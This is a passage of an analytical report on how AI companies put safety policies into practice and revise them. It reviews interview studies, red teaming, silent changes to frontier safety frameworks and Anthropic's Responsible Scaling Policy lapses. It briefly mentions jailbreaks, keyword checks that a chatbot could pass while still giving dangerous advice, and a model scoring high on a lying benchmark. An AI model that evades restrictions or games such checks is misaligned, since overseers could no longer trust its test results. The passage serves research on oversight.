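University laboratories may be the closest comparison. Huising and Silbey (2013) argue in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* that these laboratories often escape regulation because professors have high status, outsiders find the work hard to understand, and policy is only loosely connected to practice. Senior AI researchers also have high status and do work that is hard for outsiders to understand. It is harder to tell from outside whether policy is as loosely connected to their practice, and this may vary within a company. Gray and Silbey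 found in *Governing Inside the Organization* that people's views of a regulator depended on their position, expertise and autonomy, so a head of safety and a junior engineer might describe the same rule quite differently.

**Support and objections.** Many AI staff take catastrophic risk seriously, which should make them more willing to follow safety rules. But blasters and firefighters follow rules partly to protect themselves, while an evaluator who skips a test mostly puts strangers at risk. AI safety rules therefore get less support from self-interest and depend more on whether colleagues respect someone who delays a launch. A checklist could help a junior evaluator object, as it helped Robin, although Robin was resisting another firefighter and had the rest of the group's support. Interviews with people who build AI give more direct evidence of how such objections are received.

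The catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks address are even less visible than white finger. Road workers knew people with the condition, and that still didn't persuade them. Nobody at an AI company knows a victim of a model-assisted biological attack, so staff have to trust a rule whose benefits they may never see. They could learn something from more frequent harms, such as cyberattacks and failures of internal monitoring, but a rule that works well against these may not work against a rarer danger.

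Automation is the largest difference between AI companies and these workplaces, where people mostly applied the rules by hand. A release system that checks for a completed test record is harder to get past than a guard watching a driver pretend to wear a seat belt. But it can still approve a record that someone filled in from memory at the end of the day, unless the testing software writes the record itself.

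## Interviews and fieldwork with people who build AI

Most research on how people who build AI handle rules comes from interviews about "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and similar concerns. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them about it. We therefore know much more about what practitioners say they do than about what they actually do, and interviewees are unlikely to admit to a researcher that they skipped a test.

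### From volunteers to job titles

In the early studies, companies often dealt with unfair models only because someone happened to notice a problem. Some developers started informal checks after casual conversations with colleagues.

In 2019, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd described "ethics owners", the staff who handled ethics at technology companies. Employers sometimes told them to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. The three researchers thought the work conflicted with beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that technology can solve most problems, that talented people rise to the top, and that markets produce the best outcomes. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with practitioners at major companies about which organisational structures helped or hindered them. Deng and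 colleagues cite it as one of many studies that found pressure for profit and speed left responsible-AI work short of resources.

Studies since 2023 describe more formal arrangements, including specialist jobs, regular testing procedures and review boards. Some companies also count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. This is better evidence of change than a comparison of different people in different years, though it still measures impressions.

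The improvement is probably real, but Deng and colleagues aren't entirely neutral judges of it, since five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research. They also report that more than 120 of the 161 papers describe companies giving responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Startups generally had more trouble than large companies. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners in various roles and industries also said their employers valued speed and measurable performance over sustained ethical reflection.

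### How developers turned "AI safety" into a list of faults

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of an abstract aim becoming an engineering task. The researchers studied developers who build products on models trained by others. They analysed 16 interviews, surveyed 86 practitioners, and sorted 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms.

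The interviewers first asked broadly what people thought about AI safety. One developer had worked on checking that a model's answers didn't break local laws or offend anyone. Another mentioned users tricking the model into ignoring its restrictions, stolen data, racist output, invented facts, and serious bugs in code copied from a model. A third brought up privacy and answers that no document supported.

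Engineers can address each of these faults. The developers removed personal details from training data, filtered the model's output, and rewrote its instructions when its replies were rude. Fourteen of the 16 described testing for failures, but some tests were much more thorough than others. Some teams combined automated measures with human reviewers, while one developer described picking some questions at random and checking whether the answers were safe.

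Far fewer developers described studying the risks before they started building. Five looked into the model's known weaknesses, and three considered who would use the product and what might be sensitive for them. One said he had ended up testing for "the problems that I see" and not for unexpected ones.

Company policies often left developers to settle the details. One banned any "untrusted third-party library" (code from outside the company) but didn't make clear what counted as "untrusted", so developers sometimes had to decide. In the survey, 79% of respondents agreed that gaps like this were a problem. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), based on seven interviews and a survey of 51 practitioners, similarly found a lack of practical frameworks for making ethical decisions during software development.

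Survey respondents gave irresponsible or unintended use of the software 4.2 out of 5 for importance, the lowest rating of eight concerns. It played a part in 31% of the reported incidents, and deliberate misuse played a part in 28%. Developers may pay less attention to misuse because it depends on what people do after release, which is harder to test than a model's output. However, the incident database relies on public submissions and news coverage, so these percentages don't show how common each problem is.

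The study may also exaggerate how narrowly developers think. When participants brought up superintelligence or carbon emissions, the interviewers steered them back to technical failures. Only two of the 16 worked on systems that could directly kill people or cause serious damage, so most had little reason at work to think about catastrophes.

Companies deliberately make a similar translation in their frontier safety frameworks, turning "severe harm" into a threat model, a threshold and a test. Because they write down the main steps, a colleague or outsider can object that the test misses part of the danger. But evaluators still choose the individual questions and, like the developers, may test mainly for the problems they already have in mind.

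### Testing at the end of the schedule

In red teaming, people attack a model to find harmful behaviour before users do. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were closely involved in it, at technology companies, universities and government projects. Eleven described red teaming that started only after the software had been built, and four described cases where it started just before release.

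A serious flaw found late in a project is difficult to deal with. One team testing weather software got in through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The defenders could not fix this because the weakness was in the system's basic design. Managers were furious, ordered the team to stop its attacks, and later hinted that its approach to testing was unsustainable. On another project, the boss suggested on the fifth day of testing that the red team let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

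The testers were also often too junior to resist. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and in another, the whole red team was four part-time interns.

More than half of the participants had less than a year's red-teaming experience, and many tested for offensive or banned content, so their accounts may not be typical of specialist teams at frontier labs. But Western studies describe similar time pressure. Deng and colleagues cite practitioners who had to fit their evaluations into a product team's schedule and could check for bias only superficially.

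Some late testing is unavoidable, but leaving all of it until the end is dangerous. If a frontier lab tests early checkpoints and starts preparing safeguards before it has a final answer, a bad result in the last week will be less disruptive, and managers will have less reason to want to dismiss it.

### Scores and keyword lists

A score or checklist can gradually replace the aim it was supposed to serve. Ren and colleagues interviewed an expert who had tested a government chatbot using a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive keywords, compiled by government agencies and companies that monitor the internet. He wrote prompts and checked whether the chatbot repeated any of the words. At a social media company, each member of a four-person team monitored a different set of keywords, and their discussions didn't go beyond the list. A chatbot could pass both checks and still give dangerous advice in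 polite language.

The same thing happens with more sophisticated measures. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what they meant, then used the ones they picked to argue their model was fair.

The sociological idea of decoupling can explain part of this. Sociologists describe one gap between formal policy and daily work, and another between means and ends, in which staff follow the policy faithfully but it does little for its stated purpose. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, consider AI ethics especially prone to the second gap because its results are hard to measure. At a frontier lab, an audit of whether staff had run the required tests would reveal the first gap, but not whether the tests were poor measures of the danger. To find that out, someone would have to compare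 the scores with other evidence, such as what skilled attackers could get the model to do.

Giving up metrics would cause problems of its own. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff struggled partly because their employers rewarded measurable results and they had few to show. Practitioners whose performance targets included documentation kept doing it even though it was laborious. Even a crude test may do more good than a subtle judgement if the test can stop a launch and everyone ignores the judgement.

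### Getting colleagues to agree

Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and online seminars in 2022. Product teams were usually friendly, and one interviewee recalled colleagues saying they were happy to help. But ethics staff often lacked the authority and resources to get products changed, so they had to persuade people one at a time.

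Frequent reorganisations made this harder. An ethics worker might spend months getting to know a product manager before the company moved one of them to another team. What they had agreed, and why, could then easily be forgotten. Product launches also took priority, so a concern that might delay one was at risk of being dropped.

People who raised concerns therefore took a personal risk, and those from marginalised backgrounds suffered most. Four interviewees wouldn't let the researchers record them. Also in 2023, David Widder and colleagues published a study of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked in software. They found that even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their ethical concerns, both because they worried about their own position and because of their organisations' incentives. Helping engineers recognise ethical problems is of limited use if they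 can't act on them.

Deng and colleagues found that many practitioners strengthened their case by pointing to current or expected regulation, customers who had asked for safer products, or the company's reputation. Formal authority can make persuasion unnecessary. One developer interviewed by Gao and colleagues took questions about customers' data to the legal or compliance team and said, "if they say no, I just stop".

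Frontier safety frameworks give this kind of authority, at least on paper, to some people, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so safety staff at these companies may depend less on charm than the ethics workers did. But someone still has to persuade a busy team that a change is "significant" enough to send for review, and that conversation may resemble the ones Ali and colleagues heard about.

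### Why so little research comes from inside the labs

None of these studies shows how staff at a frontier lab apply a policy on catastrophic risk. Most participants worked on fairness or ethics at large technology companies, or built products on other people's models. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how well findings from older kinds of machine learning apply to companies that develop the most capable general models. They recommend studying OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may create different problems.

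AI safety research rarely studies people. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 24 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.1%) studied people, compared with 10.5% of the ethics papers. That count includes studies of any group, such as a product's users, so studies of developers must be even rarer.

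The 1% figure doesn't cover all research on AI developers, however. The ten conferences don't include the main ones on human-computer interaction, where researchers publish much of this work. Ali and colleagues' study appeared at a conference that Silva did include, but it would probably count as ethics under the survey's definitions.

Lack of time and money is part of the explanation. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents valued research on people more than they practised it, and named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by funding and finding participants. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had abandoned a study of people using AI that would have cost about $300,000. A third said fieldwork could take ten times as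 long as other research on people and still produce a smaller study.

Getting people to talk is also difficult. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 13 took part. The few who agree may be unusually proud of or unhappy with their work.

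Anonymity is harder to protect in a small field. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study of one specialised area of AI, describes its participants' employers, job titles, technologies and locations only in general terms, so that readers can't identify them. At a frontier lab, colleagues might be able to guess the name from "a person who approves biology evaluations". But if the researcher removes the role, readers can't tell whether the speaker had the power to stop a launch.

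Researchers sometimes use interviews because they can't get access to observe the work directly. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) gives this as one reason for its 22 interviews with red teamers. The interviewers asked participants about datasets and articles they had published, which made it harder to give an idealised account. This technique is sensible but would work less well for studying launch decisions at a frontier lab, where the most useful documents are internal.

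### What an ethnographer would need to see

An ethnographer would need to follow one rule through several launches, starting before anyone knew which launches would be controversial, much as Barley did with the hospital scanners. Touring the office or attending only the final launch meeting would reveal little, because staff may already have settled the important questions by then.

If a rule requires new tests after a "significant" change to a model, an ethnographer would need to hear engineers decide whether to mention a change to the safety team, and to see the changes they didn't mention. For models that were tested, the ethnographer would want the original test plan and the one staff carried out, the results they discarded, and successive drafts of the report. Records of who changed the testing software, and when, could show whether someone moved a pass mark before or after seeing a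 score.

Private conversations would be just as important. An evaluator might explain over lunch why she hadn't objected in a meeting, while the minutes would show only that everyone agreed. The researcher would also need to watch routine launches that went well, since studying only disputes would repeat the main weakness of accident research.

A company would have legitimate reasons to refuse researchers some access. Notes on how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous, and details of security systems would help thieves. Neither risk justifies keeping researchers out entirely, and some labs have already let outside safety reviewers in. The company could check a manuscript for dangerous details and trade secrets, and the researcher could delay publication until the models were out of date. To keep the findings credible, the access agreement would have to prevent the company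 from vetoing embarrassing conclusions, and someone other than the company should pay the researcher.

Deng and colleagues suggest another option, in which researchers join the organisation's daily work or employees study their own workplace. Either would understand the technical arguments sooner and hear more gossip. But an employee who wrote an unflattering account would take the same personal risk as the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study.

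## What changes when companies rewrite their safety policies

Outsiders can rarely watch an AI company apply its safety policy, but anyone can download two versions of the policy and compare them. Comparing them is slow because the documents are long and companies rearrange them between versions. Most readers rely on the company's own account of what it changed, usually a changelog or a blog post.

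*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) was the first study to measure how complete companies' accounts of changes to their safety policies are. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, defines a silent revision as a material change to a published commitment that the company's account does not identify. Zhu found that most material changes were silent by a strict standard, and that companies weakened existing commitments more often than they strengthened them. Both findings depend partly on how Zhu counted.

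### How Zhu compared the versions

Twelve companies had published frameworks, and Zhu collected the public versions of all of them. Seven had issued more than one numbered or dated version, which gave 19 revisions. Zhu used 12 of these revisions for the main results.

Zhu compared the policies by their commitments, meaning statements in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. The 12 pairs of versions contained 710 commitments. For each one in the older text, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the newer text and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A commitment counted as relocated if it now appeared only in another document or in a non-binding list of recommendations. Commitments with no counterpart in the older text counted as additions.

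Zhu treated a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what had to happen in response to a result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted, but rewording a sentence without changing its force did not. If a company strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu classified the commitment as weakened.

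Zhu then read the company's account as if it were the only source. A change was announced if a reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the company named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it was silent. This gives two rates:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
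- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) when it moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 0.67. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 27 ÷ 86 = 0.31.

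Anthropic announced the best-known change in that revision, the end of its unilateral promise to pause. It only partly announced a change to when it had to reassess a model. The old policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the scale of training, or after six months of other improvements. Anthropic described its new reporting schedule but did not mention that it had dropped the fourfold trigger. One of the changes it did not announce was the removal of a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

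### What the companies changed

Companies published some account of eight of the 12 revisions. The other four were all by xAI, which published no account of its revisions. The table gives Zhu's counts for the eight.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
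| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
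| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Of the 392 material changes, 64% were silent under the strict reading and 30% under the lenient one. The rates differ because a third of the changes were partly announced. In those cases, the company pointed readers to roughly the right part of the policy but left them to find the change.

Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 additions are also counted as changes. Which figure is fairer depends on how much the new commitments are worth, and Zhu did not try to weigh them.

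Weakenings (including removals and relocations) were silent more often than strengthenings, at 70% against 52% under the strict reading. One of the most serious silent weakenings came in version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP. The first version committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account. OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models with a discretionary clause about third-party testing, and none of the 12 items in its changelog covered this.

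Some partial announcements give readers very little idea of what changed. When Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve, it wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, but one that had referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024 now referred only to "historical rates".

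Three of the 12 revisions went against the trend by strengthening more existing commitments than they weakened. The smallest, xAI's of December 2025, strengthened three and weakened one. Google DeepMind's, in April 2026, strengthened ten and weakened six. The company's published account of its changes was the most complete of the eight, but it clearly announced eight of the strengthenings and none of the weakenings. Meta's revision strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57. Meta openly listed its most important weakening, which changed the rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A year earlier, though, it had replaced the file for version 1.1 with an altered one under the same number. The new file no longer covered models that matched the most capable existing ones without exceeding them.

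Readers did not reliably learn more from a longer explanation. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, yet two-thirds of the changes were still silent under the strict reading. The best format was a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu separately traced the revision from 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. A reader with only Anthropic's two written summaries would have missed two of the five under the strict reading.

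### How far to trust the counts

Zhu was the only human coder. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first pass, and other runs and versions of Claude did the later checks. Because the study included Anthropic's policies, it would have been better to use other companies' models for the checks, and better still to use a second human coder.

Two of the Claude models recoded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on whether a change was material, but much less on whether the company had announced it. On the second question, their agreement scores were 0.59 and 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

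The lenient rate is also less stable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. If we count by section of the policy instead of by commitment, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The difference between weakenings and strengthenings almost disappears under the lenient reading, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Companies were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change completely, but when they did mention a change, they were less likely to describe it clearly if it was a weakening.

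Leaving the redlined revisions out of the main results made the companies look somewhat worse. If all five were as small as the one Zhu traced, including them would lower the strict rate to about 60%. Nobody has studied the safety policies of banks or airlines in this way, so we don't know whether AI companies are unusual.

### Why so much goes unannounced

Zhu uses a different theory for each of the main results. The large share of partly announced changes fits structural secrecy, Vaughan's idea that the division of labour keeps people from seeing the whole. The people who write a changelog describe the changes they meant to make, theme by theme, and may not notice every commitment that changed. But structural secrecy would not explain why weakenings are harder to see than strengthenings. Zhu thinks that difference fits decoupling, because an organisation that keeps a formal policy for outsiders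 has reason to advertise what it adds and play down what it loosens.

The first explanation is plausible, but I would put less weight on the second. Decoupling is a gap between policy and daily work, whereas Zhu compared two kinds of document that companies write for outsiders. The coding rules also suggest a more innocent explanation. Suppose a company writes "we strengthened our governance procedures" after strengthening five procedures and weakening five others. Zhu's rules would count the five strengthenings as announced and the five weakenings as only partly announced, because the sentence gives the wrong direction for them. An employee who had worked on the improvements could easily write that sentence without meaning to hide anything. Zhu acknowledges this possibility and draws no conclusion about motive.

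### How much the policies required in the first place

Weakening a safety policy changes little if the policy required little to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the same twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossibly high standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

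The companies lost many points for vague language. Most used phrases such as "may consider" that let them decide later whether to pause, and none scored above 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. Eight of the twelve scored zero on whether they had an executive in charge of risk.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a thin policy would score badly, and a company could score well without keeping its commitments. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where it would normally have reported them. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its RSP, which it has since replaced.

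In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what OpenAI's policy would stop anyone from doing. They sorted its clauses by whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow an action, defining a demand as something people cannot work around, unlike a request. They concluded that the policy requests tests for a few dangers but demands no tests, because the chief executive controls the resources for testing and can decide without the Safety Advisory Group.

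This is a useful way to read a policy, but the method partly determines the result. Coggins and colleagues describe the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no written rule could require anything, though software that blocked any release lacking a completed test record could. They also wrote before SB 53 made it possible to penalise a company for breaking its own framework.

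The paper is less convincing when it says that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with medium capability, since its main evidence is that OpenAI deleted the "medium" level from the text. The paper also counts 21 of 24 categories of AI risk as low priorities for the framework. Many of these, such as unfair discrimination, are outside the purpose of a policy on catastrophes, and OpenAI tests for some of them elsewhere.

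### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some commitments can weaken without further rewriting. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that six companies' policies measured risk at least partly against what rivals had already released. The clearest cases were Anthropic and OpenAI, whose policies allowed them to lower their safeguards if a rival had an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

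These provisions expanded over time. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. By October 2024 it could do so if a rival was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it promised to press the US government for regulation if it used the exception. OpenAI had no such clause in 2023 and added one in April 2025. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to delaying development as needed when it has clear evidence that it is ahead, but the commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

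The argument for these clauses is fairly strong. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, expensive safeguards on a similar model may protect nobody and may drive customers away from the more careful company.

To use such a clause properly, though, a company has to show that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would add little risk. Judging how dangerous a model is is difficult even for a company with full access to it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards, as a precaution, because it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. It would know far less about a rival's model, and rivals keep some of their safeguards secret.

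The last step also requires that attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The argument mostly fails for accidents, such as bad medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model.

Williams and colleagues worry that safety standards could erode gradually as well as collapse suddenly. If each decision to match a rival raised the total risk by only 3%, which a company might reasonably call negligible, ten such decisions by various companies would raise it by 34%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but that limit still depends on the least careful company.

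Even specialists find it hard to track clauses that compare a company's risk with its competitors'. Two groups of researchers read the February and September 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's policy and gave conflicting accounts. Williams and colleagues say that the February version introduced the idea and the September version removed one explicit line about it. Stelling and colleagues say that the February version had no such provision and the September version added one.

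### The July 2026 review

In July 2026 several news outlets reported that AI companies were backing away from their safety promises. Their source was the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger limit, and that some had made these pledges depend on competitors. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+.

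The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of the graders share its concerns. Each grader chose how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute kept the individual grades confidential, so we can't tell how much the weakened pledges lowered a company's grade. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same review that criticised it for weakening its pledge, perhaps partly because it had added 57 commitments.

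Anyone can check the finding about pause pledges against the policies, so it does not depend on the graders' opinions. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) went further, saying that the companies had "quietly backed away" from some protocols, which is misleading for the most prominent changes. Anthropic explained the end of its unilateral pause at length, Meta listed its change to the rule for high-risk models, and OpenAI included its clause about rivals in its changelog. The silent revisions that Zhu found mostly affected less prominent commitments, although the 2024 change to Anthropic's pause promise is a serious exception.

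### Learning or normalization?

A company might loosen its safety policy because it has learned that a rule was badly designed, or because it has grown used to a risk that once worried it (normalizing deviance). Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of the policies to distinguish the two. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become stronger or more carefully qualified. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and exceptions for competition should become more entrenched.

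The direction of the changes fits normalization better, since most changes to existing commitments weakened them and the clauses about rivals spread. But a company can also learn that a rule is too strict, and the proposed test would tend to count that against the company. A company that openly says it is loosening a rule because of competition, as Anthropic did with version 3.0, is also not normalizing deviance in Vaughan's sense, because it has noticed the danger and made a choice that others can dispute.

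Zhu's corpus dates every version, so someone could compare the revisions with a calendar of model releases and safety incidents. I doubt this would show much about what prompted them. Suppose a company has five rivals and each releases an important model every three months. On any given day, each rival has about a one in three chance of having released one in the past month, and there is an 87% chance that at least one has. Most revisions would therefore come soon after a rival's release, whether or not the release prompted them. Safety information is harder to date, because much of it comes from internal tests that companies publish late or never.

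The dates also suggest that deadlines were a third cause. Eight companies published or revised a framework between 3 and 17 February 2025, when the policies they had promised at Seoul were due. Anthropic published its separate compliance document on 19 December 2025 and xAI published a new version of its framework on 30 December, just before SB 53 took effect. Meeting these deadlines is little evidence that the companies were either learning or drifting.

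A better test is how a company treated a particular rule before rewriting it. The clearest published example is from xAI. In August 2025 its framework set a release limit that a model should lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on work by the Midas Project, an advocacy group that monitors AI companies' policies. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. The limit was still in the December version of the framework, but in June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general statement about acceptable risk and published no account of the change.

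This looks a lot like a rule that weakened in practice and was then removed from the text. It is only one case, though, and the company may have had a good reason to distrust the test. To find out, we would need to know who first proposed dropping the number, when, and what evidence they had.

A rule can also change in practice while its text stays the same. Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company upgraded Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that it had done additional tests. Comparing versions of the policy would not have revealed this dispute.

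### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. Microsoft's entry, for example, could have read: "We will discuss improvements to this framework every twelve months instead of every six. This is weaker."

Existing rules are less specific. California's SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company could meet either requirement with a few general paragraphs about its reasons, and an outsider would still have to compare the texts line by line. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but there is no sign yet that it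 has made companies' accounts of their changes more complete.

Anthropic's version 3.0 shows why a justification and a list of changes are both useful. Stelling and colleagues rightly cite it as a good example of a company explaining its reasons in public, but 58 of its 86 material changes were silent under the strict reading.

Redlines would be the easiest requirement to enforce, because software can produce them and nobody has to decide which changes are material. But a redline of a heavily rewritten policy may mark almost every line, and it doesn't show which edits matter. The redline for version 3.1 of the RSP marked all five changes, but Anthropic never said whether two of them made the policy stricter or looser. A company should therefore publish a redline along with the list of material changes, so readers can check one against the other.

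A company that rewrites its safety policy should keep the old versions online. Anthropic's compliance document has a detailed changelog, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the changelog is complete.

The main risk of requiring companies to list changes to their safety policies is that they would write fewer and vaguer commitments, since they would rarely have to report an embarrassing change to a vague promise. The requirement would work better alongside minimum standards for what a policy must contain. Making the list would take little work, because the people revising a policy already have both versions. In Europe, companies that have signed the Code must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, so the office could start checking their lists against the texts without any new power to collect documents.

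## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in daily use, 2023 to 2026

Comparing versions of a policy shows little of what staff did between them. When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy, described some of the ways earlier versions had affected work inside the company (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). He thought the policy had made Anthropic's models harder to misuse, but that its effects on security were mixed. He also thought it had begun to distort the company's judgement about its highest thresholds.

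Karnofsky is well informed but far from neutral. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted one, and joined the staff in January 2025. A month later he started pushing for the rewrite, which he later led. He is married to one of Anthropic's founders, so he has a financial interest in its success. He therefore had reason to describe the old rules as flawed. But he volunteers several things that a press office would have left out, and his best example of the policy working comes from the version he wanted to replace.

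### Four lapses in the first year

Karnofsky saw little of the RSP's first year. The main evidence about that year is a review that Anthropic published with version 2.0 in October 2024. The company disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's "full letter", including the round of tests it finished three days late.

Staff had also replaced some placeholder tests of a model's ability to work on its own with tests they thought were better. On one reading of the policy, they should have amended it first. Some other tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. These tests may have underestimated what the model could do.

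The fourth lapse concerned a safety margin. Tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still short of the danger level by the equivalent of a sixfold increase in training scale. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to do this. Nobody knew how to measure such a gap with confidence, so staff relied on rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and it responded to three of them by changing the rule. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Version 2.0 extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with "informal estimates". It also stopped specifying tests in advance and instead called for a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. For the missing techniques, the company mainly changed what staff did, by keeping track of such gaps.

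The rules thus came to match what staff were already doing. This didn't necessarily make the rules weaker. Nobody could make the measurement that the sixfold margin required, so removing it probably reduced protection only a little. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, although a company's review of itself covers only the lapses it noticed and chose to report.

### A public target for resisting jailbreaks

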